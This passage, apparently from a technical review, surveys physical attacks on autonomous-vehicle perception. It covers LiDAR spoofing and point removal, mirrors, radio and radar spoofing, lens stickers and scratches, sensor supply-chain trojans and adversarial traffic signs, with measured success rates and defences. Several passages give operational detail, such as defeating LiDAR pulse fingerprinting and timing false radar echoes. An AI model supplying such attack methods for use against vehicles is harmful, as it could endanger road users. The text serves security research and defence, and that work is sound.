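A LiDAR with timing randomisation waits a slightly different time before each pulse. The attacker can still hit the receiver but cannot predict when the LiDAR will fire, so each false point lands at the wrong distance. The Horizon's waiting time varied over a range of 300 nanoseconds, enough to misplace a point by up to 45 m. The Helios's waiting time varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, equivalent to 0.75 m of distance.

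Sato's team then simulated attempts to make PointPillars detect a fake car, using the errors they had measured on five LiDARs that randomize their timing. The results depended heavily on the driving data used to train the detector.

| Training data | Injection success, fixed timing | Average success, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
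| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The detectors trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data reported a car from as few as ten points, so scattering the injected points barely protected them. The same sensitivity made them harder to attack by removing points. The simulation assumed errors of 1.5 m for the Helios, twice what the researchers' formula gives for 5 nanoseconds, so it may overstate how well that sensor resists injection.

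Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR distinguish its own pulses from others. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, separated by a varying gap, and apparently accepts only returns with the same gap. Random attack pulses matched the gap often enough to affect about 2% of the points in the attacked area.

Those few points help injection attacks much more than removal attacks. A sensitive detector may still report a car when only 100 random points from a false car get through, and in simulation this level of fingerprinting reduced injection success by only 3% on average. Removing 100 points from a real car leaves most of the car's points in place. Fingerprinting reduced removal success by 63% on average, and the XT32 had no collisions in any of the driving simulations.

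A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If the LiDAR divides the same power among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original, so four pulses would halve it. Timing randomisation does not reduce range, and the researchers recommend it for all future LiDARs.

### From the roadside at 60 km/h

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported trials at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, with the laser on the roadside and the vehicle up to 110 m away. The fastest earlier physical test on a moving LiDAR had been at about 5 km/h.

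Aim is harder than timing at this range. At 100 m, a beam that is off by one degree misses by about 1.7 m, and one that is off by a tenth of a degree misses by 17 cm. The sensor is also hard to find in ordinary pictures, and a detector trained on them found it at 5 m but never at 10 m. The researchers instead located the LiDAR by the infrared light it emits, which worked at much longer distances.

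A person drove the test vehicle along a private road past a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The table gives the share of frames at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The Horizon has no fingerprinting, but the AT128 does, and the researchers used a different attack against it.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
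|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The main result, a success rate of at least 96% at distances down to 20 m, is for the Horizon. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake, not counting reaction time, so it can't stop in time if it first detects a pedestrian closer than that. The success rate did not fall as the vehicle went faster, which suggests that the aiming system could still track it.

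The attack on the AT128 bypasses fingerprinting by firing pulses more frequently. Suppose the LiDAR accepts a gap between pulses that is wrong by up to 50 nanoseconds. Attack pulses 500 nanoseconds apart would match by chance about 10% of the time, and pulses 50 nanoseconds apart would always match. Firing that fast overheats and weakens the laser, so the attacker fires only while the LiDAR scans the object to be hidden. The attacker therefore needs to know the timing of the scan roughly, but not the timing of each pulse. In stationary tests, the attack removed all the points in the target area from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32, while the earlier attack removed at most about 20%.

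In the road tests, the evidence that the attack works on the AT128 is good only at long distances. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. In the last 10 m, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack, though there were only four runs at each speed. The researchers blame the attack's weaker results at short range mainly on their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the laser.

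They also injected a false wall in front of a vehicle with a VLP-32c, whose timing is fixed. At 60 km/h, the wall averaged about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 m away. A flat wall is probably easy to fake on a sensor whose false points come in pairs, since neighbouring points on a wall are at similar distances.

A person drove in all the 60 km/h tests, so they measured detection and not the vehicle's response. To test the response, the researchers used a small vehicle with the older VLP-32c LiDAR, controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car without the attack, but hit it during the attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall. The researchers kept the speeds low for safety and because the test road was short.

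The attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, because the equipment could turn only from side to side. Sato and Suzuki's team argue that vehicles travel fast mostly on such roads, and that the attacker could widen the beam vertically to handle other roads.

### Newer defences against laser attacks

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a LiDAR chip that picks new random fingerprint settings for every shot. In its threat model, the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot predict those settings.

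Detecting a removal attack is easier than recovering from it. Both of Sato's teams note that the scattered points form a distinctive random pattern, which software could recognise and then slow the vehicle. But the pattern contains almost no information about the hidden car. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of the light that reached the receiver, before the LiDAR reduces it to points.

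### Moving the car on its own map

Some self-driving systems also use LiDAR to work out where the car is. The software aligns the latest point cloud with a map or an earlier scan. An attacker who alters the points can shift the car's estimated position to one side, even if every car and pedestrian remains visible.

Disturbing LiDAR points at random usually fails, because enough undisturbed points remain for the victim to match its scan correctly. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) therefore drove the victim's route in advance and calculated which points were most important for determining its position. An attack is harder on a street lined with buildings, where useful points lie in every direction, than in an open area, where they may all lie within the roughly 80 degrees that one laser can affect.

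In real-world tests, the attack caused position errors of at least 4.2 m with three common methods. An error of 0.29 m is enough to put a car on the lane line of a local road. But the researchers assumed a fixed route, such as a bus route, and a vehicle that located itself by LiDAR alone. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extend the attack to cities and indoor spaces by changing the false points over time. They also propose a defence that compares the LiDAR estimate of the vehicle's movement with data from its motion sensors, which a laser doesn't affect.

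### Radio interference

An attacker can also use radio waves to disturb a LiDAR's circuits, as with a camera's wiring. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five LiDARs and removed points from all of them, although four had random timing and three used coded pulses. The interference acts on the circuits behind the optics, so it doesn't have to imitate a reflection. On the three LiDARs with coded pulses, only some of the points disappeared.

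The points vanished because the interference drowned out the signal from the light receiver at some radio frequencies and disturbed the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition at others. One LiDAR was at about 40°C but registered temperatures between −200 and 150°C, and its fault protection apparently discarded the points.

Aim mattered much less than with a laser. At 1 m, the attack could still hide a car with the antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side. Distance was the main limit, and the attack reached at most 5.5 m in stationary tests. Jin and colleagues also tried it on a VLP-16 moving at under 10 km/h. The detector missed the attacker's car in 87.2% of frames when that car drove close to the victim, and in 83.5% when it was parked by the road within 4 m of the victim.

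The radio attack could add points as well as remove them. With synchronised signals, Jin and colleagues injected more than 16,000 points into a stationary VLP-16, forming a false wall almost all the way round it. They also made two LiDARs shut down until somebody restarted them, but only from 30 and 50 cm away, close enough for an attacker to cover the sensor with tape instead. They did not test the attack on a commercial self-driving car.

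### Mirrors

A mirror needs neither timing nor power, because it redirects the LiDAR's own pulses. If a mirror 5 m from the LiDAR reflects a pulse onto a wall 3 m from the mirror, the pulse travels 16 m out and back. The LiDAR therefore places a point 8 m away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. Random timing and fingerprints shouldn't prevent this, since the pulse is genuine.

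In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used a 60 by 40 cm mirror to hide a traffic cone 4 m in front of a stationary car. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried. The LiDAR would have detected a sheet of cardboard placed in front of the cone, but the mirror deflected the pulses, and Autoware marked the space as free.

Yahia and colleagues created a false object by placing an array of mirrors at the corner of a junction. With two mirror tiles, Autoware detected an unknown object. With four it detected a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. A self-driving vehicle travelling at 8 km/h stopped for the false car. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the car appeared suddenly at close range and caused hard braking, while at 60 degrees it appeared before the vehicle began to turn. The rear-end collisions they report happened only in simulation.

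The attacker has to choose the mirror's position and angle in advance, and the false object changes or vanishes as the vehicle moves. A thermal camera can help a defender detect the attack, because in the researchers' tests the mirror looked cooler than the road and the false car gave off no heat of its own. Comparing the LiDAR data with data from other sensors could also reveal that they disagree.

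### Radar

Radar also measures distance from an echo, but car radars commonly send a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already sending a higher frequency, and the difference between the two is

slope of the chirp × 2 × distance ÷ c.

If the transmitted frequency rises by 30 MHz per microsecond, each metre of distance to an object adds 0.2 MHz to the difference between the transmitted and received frequencies. An object at 30 m therefore gives a difference of 6 MHz.

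This gives a radar attacker an option that a LiDAR relay lacks. A relay 30 m away could raise the frequency of the copy it sends back by 4 MHz, which would shrink the difference to 2 MHz and make the false object appear at 10 m, nearer than the relay. The attacker has to know the slope of the chirp, but may be able to measure it. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes MadRadar, a system that estimates an unfamiliar radar's slope and cycle time in real time.

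A radar also measures speed, by comparing the echoes of successive chirps. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars, the wavelength is about 3.9 mm. If chirps are 50 microseconds apart, an object approaching at 10 m/s moves 0.5 mm between them and shortens the round trip by 1 mm, about a quarter of a wavelength. An attacker can imitate this by shifting each false echo by a quarter of a wavelength relative to the last. Direction is harder to fake because the radar works it out from the angle of the arriving echo, and the false echo comes from wherever the attacker is.

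*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments with a Tesla Model S in which false signals made the radar detect obstacles that did not exist or miss real ones. In another experiment, on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ, a single system changed both the measured distance and the measured speed. The two changes must be consistent for the false object to look real, because a car that appears to approach at 10 m/s should be 1 m nearer after a tenth of a second. These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work on a passing car.

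## Getting to the sensor: position, time, cost and exposure

How close an attacker has to get, and for how long, depends on the attack. Someone has to operate a roadside laser while the car approaches, but a mirror on the corner of a junction works with nobody near it. The table compares five places a physical attacker may have to reach.

| Place to reach | Time needed there | After the attacker leaves | Who might notice | Trials on the target |
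|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public place in the sensor's view | Minutes, to put up a sign or mirror | The effect lasts until someone removes the object | Anyone passing | One per passing car, with little feedback |
| A line of sight to the sensor | As long as the effect has to last | The effect stops | Anyone who sees the equipment or a visible beam | A few seconds per passing car, many on a fixed device |
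| A spot within a few metres | As long as the effect has to last | The effect usually stops | People nearby | Many, if the device stays put |
| The sensor's surface | One unattended visit | The effect lasts until someone cleans or replaces the part | Whoever inspects the sensor | Usually one, after practice on a similar device |
| The supply chain | One change during design, manufacture or repair | The change stays for the sensor's life | Whoever tests or opens the sensor | Any number before delivery |

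### Leaving an object or staying nearby

Many attackers have to choose between leaving something visible and staying near the target. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) rates attacks from 71 papers on cars, drones and automated guided vehicles. Stickers were among the cheapest, at under $100, and the attacker can leave after putting them up, but people can see them. Laser pulses that create false LiDAR points are hard to notice, but the equipment costs over $1,000 and the attacker has to be there to use it. People may notice sound aimed at motion sensors, and the attacker also has to stay.

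Mirrors are also cheap. Those that made Autoware detect a false car cost under $60, according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026).

An attacker who puts up a patch on a public road learns little from watching the traffic, because most cars have human drivers and an onlooker can't easily tell which ones rely on a camera. An attacker can experiment more easily with an object they own. In *CIAplates*, from the same USENIX programme, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a digital licence plate, which shows the car's number on an electronic display. Changing less than 6.2% of the plate's area was enough to mislead three plate-reading systems. A driver could switch to the altered plate when passing a camera and restore the normal one afterwards.

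Some attacks need very little time. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusion of Depth* that half a second of the repeating-pattern attack on stereo cameras was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. A car at 40 km/h, the top speed in their simulations, travels 5.6 m in that time. Hiding an object takes longer, because the car can still brake if the object reappears early enough. The roadside laser that hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR worked on vehicles up to 110 m away. A car at 60 km/h covers that distance in 6.6 seconds, after which the attacker has to wait for another car.

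### More range, bigger equipment

Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks by range, equipment cost, equipment size and how much the attacker has to know about the sensor. They considered only out-of-band signals, so they left out patches and LiDAR spoofing.

| Attack | Range in tests | Equipment cost | Equipment size | Knowledge of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | Up to about 20 m | Mostly under $1,000 | Mostly hand-held or backpack | None |
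| Sound at motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Under $100 to several thousand | Often a fixed installation | Its natural frequency |
| Laser that blinds an optical sensor | Over 10 m | From under $100 | Hand-held, but fixed for steady aim at long range | None |
| Laser at microphones | Up to 25 m | Mostly $1,000 to $5,000 | Portable, but fixed for steady aim at long range | Position of the sound hole |
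| Radio waves through the air | Often 10 cm or less | Often over $5,000 | Usually a fixed installation | Frequencies its wiring picks up |
| Interference along a cable | Over 10 m in some tests | Varies widely | Varies widely | Frequencies its circuits pick up |

The entry about the sound hole comes from the Light Commands tests, which reached 110 m. Xiao and colleagues give 25 m, but their top rating for range starts at 10 m, so both distances get it.

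The main trade-off is between range and equipment. When sound and radio waves spread out freely, their intensity falls with the square of the distance, so an attack from 10 m needs about 100 times as much power as one from 1 m. More power usually means larger and more expensive equipment, can endanger the attacker, and with ultrasound can make the command audible. A directional source wastes less power, and Xiao and colleagues expect better directional sources to extend the range of future attacks.

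Lasers partly avoid the trade-off because their beams spread little. A cheap hand-held laser can blind a camera more than 10 m away. But keeping the beam on a small sensor at that distance often takes a tripod or other fixed mount, which is harder to hide.

Radio waves through the air have the worst combination of ratings. The attacker usually has to find the right frequency by testing an identical device, then place the transmitter close to the vulnerable wiring. The radio attack on LiDARs reached 5.5 m, an unusually long range. Interference sent along a power cable travels further, but the attacker must be able to connect to the same wiring.

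The prices may overstate what an attacker would pay, because researchers often use laboratory equipment that does more than the attack requires. The ranges may also be overstated, since Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attacker. "None" in the last column refers only to the sensor, so an attacker who can blind any camera may still not know what the car will do next.

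### Stickers on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, covered a camera lens with a mostly transparent sticker that carried small coloured dots. A dot on the lens is far too close to be in focus, so it appears in the picture as a soft, see-through smudge. The attacker therefore cannot use the fine patterns that work in digital attacks. For a single dot,

new pixel = (1 − a) × old pixel + a × dot colour,

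where a is the dot's opacity, which is highest at the centre and fades towards the edge. If a is 0.3, a black dot darkens a pixel from 200 to 140, but another from 50 to only 35. The size of the change depends on the scene behind the dot.

To learn which smudges were physically possible, the researchers photographed scenes with and without each of 50 printed dots. They then fixed the size, opacity and softness of the dots in their model to match the photographs. The attacker can still choose the positions of up to ten dots and give each one of ten colours. Since a position takes two numbers, that makes at most 30 values to choose. Flickering light on a rolling shutter allows up to about 3,000, and a digital attacker can set millions.

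The smudges appear in every picture, but each sticker is designed to change the label of one kind of object. One made a classifier label a keyboard as a computer mouse from most viewpoints. Across five pairs of object and target label, the classifier gave the target label about half the time on real video (the paper gives both 49.6% and 52%), and its accuracy fell to 27%. The researchers knew the classifier's weights. Somebody watching the video might not notice the smudges, but anyone who inspected the lens could find the sticker.

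### Film that turns the view

A different kind of film can mislead a car by bending light by a fixed angle, so that its sensors record recognisable objects in the wrong directions. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues covered LiDARs and cameras with this film in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which won the best paper award at VehicleSec 2026. A 20-degree shift makes an object 20 m straight ahead appear about 7 m to one side, or roughly two lane widths.

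The researchers tested the film in simulation, in a laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. A 20-degree shift seriously disrupted lane detection in camera images and estimates of the vehicle's movement from LiDAR scans. Such errors could steer a car into oncoming traffic. Object detectors placed objects wrongly but remained almost as confident as before, so a check on confidence alone would probably miss the attack. The researchers suggest looking for physical traces of the film and for inconsistencies in the scene.

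The film changes the geometry of the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights. They do have to reach the sensor, but the security writer Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that both sensors can be reached from outside the car, and he doubts that owners check them for tape.

### Scratches that look like wear

A scratch on a lens could be ordinary damage, whereas film looks suspicious once someone finds it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who gets a few moments alone with the camera while the car is parked or being serviced. Painting over the lens would be simpler, but a scratch affects the picture only when a bright headlight or reflection shines through it and creates a streak. A streak near another car can change a model's estimate of the distance to that car.

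The researchers engraved scratches on removable camera covers and filmed a car driving towards the camera. The effect was strongest at around 20 m, and in the largest case the estimated distance rose from about 20 m to 26 m. At night with the car's lights off, the same kind of scratched cover changed the average estimate by no more than 1.6%, so a routine check without a bright light might find nothing wrong.

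The attacker has to design a scratch before knowing which cars the camera will capture, and can't adjust it after leaving. In digital tests on new scenes and vehicles, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their original effect, depending on the model, the time of day and whether they were meant to make the car seem closer or further away. These tests kept the target at a similar distance and angle, which favours the attacker. But the scratch stays in place, so the attacker can wait for the right conditions to recur.

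A second lens did not prevent the attack. When He and colleagues scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, the camera reported a distance of 2 m for part of a surface that was 21 m away.

### Altering a sensor before delivery

*SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who changes a sensor's circuits before the victim installs it. A dishonest designer, chip factory or assembler could do this, and so could someone who repairs the sensor later. The altered sensor works normally until it receives a particular physical signal, such as ultrasound or laser light.

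One version adds a few simple components that respond only to a signal with the right features, such as frequency and strength. The signal must also last longer than a typical factory test, so that testing doesn't activate the attack. The other version needs fewer changes because it exaggerates a flaw the sensor already has. In the formula for ultrasound at a microphone, this would mean increasing B, the strength of the squared term, which could make a microphone that used to resist hidden commands vulnerable to them.

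The researchers altered 14 sensors that work on six physical principles. The chosen signal activated the attack more than 95% of the time on average, and the version with added components produced no false activations. Drift, background noise and response time changed by less than 5% on average before activation, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the alteration. The results don't show how easily an attacker could get altered sensors through a real supply chain.

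Some versions force the sensor to give a constant false reading, which can continue after the signal stops, until someone resets or replaces the sensor. Others let the attacker vary the reading or permanently disable the sensor. Signing the sensor's data would not help, because the reading is already false before it is converted to digital data.

Even if an attacker has access to the supply chain, somebody still has to send the activating signal later. A laser needs a line of sight to the sensor, and sound or radio waves need a nearby position. An attacker in a factory also may not know which customer will receive a particular sensor.

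### Roads, rooms and cameras overhead

An attacker can easily reach cars on a public road by putting a sign where thousands of them will pass. The attack is hard to plan, though, because each camera captures the sign for only a few seconds, from changing distances and in whatever weather there is. Other drivers and pedestrians can also see the sign.

A fixed indoor camera has a nearly constant view, often under steady lighting, so the attacker has to prepare for far fewer values of T. The printed eyeglass frames suit this setting, since their designers tested them with little variation in distance or pose. An attack that works only at short range is also less of a problem for the attacker in a room than on a road. Employees and regular visitors could try an attack on many days and see whether a door opened. However, they would have to do so on somebody else's premises, where staff may be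 watching and the camera may keep a recording of every attempt.

An attacker usually can't touch a camera on an aircraft or satellite, or keep a beam on it, and so has to change the scene below. The attacker can put a large pattern on their own roof or yard, where it could stay for months without anybody at street level noticing. The outdoor tests of printed patches on car roofs, filmed from above, give some idea of the likely effect. Satellites that take ordinary photographs need clear skies, so the results in sunlight are the better guide. In sunlight, the patches reduced the detector's confidence to about half its normal level in a car park and a quarter in a side street.

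Satellites also record less detail. In the best commercial satellite pictures, each pixel is about 30 cm across on the ground. A patch 2 m wide would span fewer than seven pixels, compared with about 36 in the aerial pictures that Shrestha and colleagues simulated. The satellite would record little more than a few blocks of average colour. The attacker can test the patch with a drone, but seldom finds out when the real camera passed over or what the software detected.

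A drone that follows a person flies much lower, and that person can carry the object used in the attack. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) describes FlyTrap, an umbrella with a pattern that makes a tracking drone come dangerously close. An attacker could then catch the drone, make it crash, or use another attack that works only at short range.

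## From a fooled model to a changed vehicle

The roadside laser trials at 60 km/h measured whether a detector missed a pedestrian, not whether a self-driving car would have braked. An attack has model-level success if it changes one model's output, and system-level success if it changes what the whole product shows or does. System-level success is usually harder to achieve, because a car's software rarely acts on a single output.

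### Why one wrong output may change nothing

Most driving software tracks objects from frame to frame. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where each object should be next and adjusts the prediction to fit the new detection. If the detector misses an object, the tracker relies on the prediction, typically for up to three seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 40 m in that time, so missing a sign that the software is already tracking may not change how the car drives. A tracker can also reject a false detection that is too far from any predicted position.

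Other parts of the system can correct an error too. If the camera misses a stop sign or a car, a map may list the sign and a LiDAR may detect the car. The camera also takes new pictures as the car moves, so a later output can correct an earlier one. If one wrong output turns a car one degree off course at 15 m/s, and the next picture arrives a twentieth of a second later, the car has by then moved 0.75 m forward and only 1.3 cm sideways, and the next correct output steers it back. If the error lasts two seconds, the car drifts about half a metre.

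Researchers who connect a few models to imitate a car can miss such corrections. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* gives an example from Baidu's Apollo. One published attack makes prediction software forecast that a parked car will move, but Apollo does not predict paths for stationary objects, so the attack would probably fail against it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool stop-sign detectors also make a car run the sign. They printed altered signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often four detectors found them in each stretch of road. They then simulated a car with a Kalman tracker that missed the sign at the corresponding rates while driving at 25, 30 and 35 mph. None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, although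 the strongest had a model-level success rate of 71.2%.

The 71.2% figure is misleading even as a measure of the attack's effect on the detector. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and the detector, YOLOv2, also failed to find unaltered stop signs beyond 20 m. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for an unaltered sign is 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Where along the car's approach an attack works matters more than its average success rate. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake. The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for the braking distance and the sizes at which a sign appears during an approach. The redesign added around 70 percentage points to the share of simulated runs in which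 the car crossed the line. Tracking protected the car well against attacks designed without considering it, but much less against the redesigned attacks.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide signs from commercial sign recognition systems. They borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from top-selling US brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

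The researchers chose three published attacks that had already worked in physical tests on models other than those used to design them: RP2, the sticker attack from Eykholt's group, and two later designs, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. Their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and their SIB did better than the original. Carmakers keep their models secret, so they designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

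The researchers tested all 30 combinations of five functions, three attacks and two surrogates, with three drives each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign every time. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. That car still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

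The published figures were a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. FTE had 89.8%, and its designers had also reported success on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

Three runs is a small sample, since an attack that works 40% of the time would succeed all three times in about 6% of tests. But none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, which suggests that a given sign works on a given car either almost always or almost never.

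The low speed probably helped the cars. They started about 50 m from the sign and took 22 seconds to reach it, seven times as long as at 35 mph, so their software had many more chances to detect it.

### A sign that the car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars stored their detections, and tested this with ordinary signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's former position, and a speed limit appeared once the car had passed that position.

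The researchers call this spatial memorisation. A tracker drops a lost object after a few seconds, but these cars kept a sign in memory until they passed its position, however long that took. The design makes sense in ordinary driving, because a driver still has to stop when a truck blocks the view of a stop sign.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection during the whole approach, while one who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once.

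Memory does not explain all the failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car that RP2 and SIB defeated had it. The RP2 and SIB signs must have prevented detection at almost every moment of the approach. In most cases, the commercial models may differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to work, and in two cases they may happen to share a weakness with them.

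### Twenty chances to detect a sign

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s can detect a sign from 30 m away and needs a tenth of a second to store the detection. It then has

30 ÷ (15 × 0.1) = 20

separate moments at which it could store the sign. Let p be the chance that an attack hides a real sign at one moment, and q the chance that it makes a false sign appear. If the moments are independent,

chance of hiding the sign throughout = p²⁰

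chance of a false sign at least once = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰.

If a vehicle checks for a sign at 20 independent moments during an approach, an attack that hides the sign must succeed at all of them. With 90% success at each moment, it hides the sign in only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of approaches. Making a false sign appear at least once is easier, and 10% success at each moment is enough to do it in 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of approaches. To hide a sign in half of all approaches, the attacker needs a success rate of 96.6% at each moment.

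Neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same place in the same light, so they are not independent, and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. The table shows what happens to the two attacks when each succeeds or fails at several moments together.

| How the 20 moments behave | Hiding, 90% at each moment | False sign, 10% at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
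| Five groups of four, with one result per group | 59% | 41% |
| One result for the whole approach | 90% | 10% |

Correlation helps an attacker who hides a sign and hinders one who fakes a sign. An attack may also fail consistently at certain distances, which has a different effect. A sticker that always hides the sign at 18 of the 20 moments and never at the other two has an average success rate of 90%, but the car detects the sign on every approach. A false sign that always works at the same two moments and never at the others has an average of only 10%, but it fools the car on every approach.

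Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to their own measurements of printed signs at six distance ranges. They averaged over three driving speeds and a range of possible storage times. The table gives results for hiding a stop sign when the attacker knows the model's weights.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
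| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 m but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 m, and that drop alone is almost enough to make the attack fail. The calculation treats the moments as independent, so the figures in the last column are probably somewhat too low.

SIB's design for making a stop sign appear worked in only about a third as many frames as its design for hiding one, but the false sign's calculated success rate over the whole approach was 87.6%. Correlation between frames would reduce that figure. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding, so the better odds for false signs are a prediction from the memory design that nobody has confirmed on these cars.

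Because the car can store what it detects, a defence against hidden signs has to restore only one detection, but a defence against false signs has to block every false detection.

### An earlier success on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had a much higher success rate with a production car. They altered speed limit signs so that the car would read a different number, and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and read the sign recognition system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, although the researchers knew nothing about the model it used.

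They had printed only their best candidates. To choose them, they showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television and photographed them from different angles, 7 to 15 m away. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views where it read the original sign correctly, and made the final choice by hand. The 40% is therefore a success rate for carefully selected signs and is not directly comparable with the 6.67% on the four later cars.

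The two teams also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it produced a wrong number or froze the recognition system, which stayed frozen for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, which was the result the later team wanted.

The signs that worked did so on almost every lap. Together with the results from the four cars, this suggests that an attacker gains most from practising on the same model of car as the target. Someone who can borrow that model can discard the signs that fail and keep one that works nearly every time.

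If a car stores the signs it reads, an attack on a speed limit sign has to alter the reading that the car keeps. The attack has to work just before the car passes the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, or at the greatest distance from which the car can read the sign if it keeps the first reading.

### When the output steers the vehicle

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle, and the new position determines the next picture. Sahu and colleagues ran such tests in 2026 on two simulated end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands, instead of joining separately trained modules. The attacks changed only the camera pictures, not the data from other sensors.

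Each system drove a 1,130 m route in dense traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence, such as 0.7 for running a red light and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A system that completed the route but hit two vehicles would score 36. The table shows the scores under simulated blur of the kind that sound can cause in a stabilised camera.

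| Frames with blur | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, so blurring every 11th frame affected fewer than two frames per second. Even this did harm, which suggests that end-to-end systems may cope worse with brief errors than software that tracks objects separately. But the evidence comes from one route, and the scores also vary for other reasons. Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine tests with simulated electromagnetic interference. It scored lower without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

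A car can score low because it gets stuck, which for a passenger is a very different failure from hitting a pedestrian. Under the strongest continuous interference, for example, Transfuser completed only 0.3% of the route and committed no offences.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used real hardware, though on a small scale. Their main test vehicle followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s, using one camera and a network that chose a point on the road to steer towards. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack.

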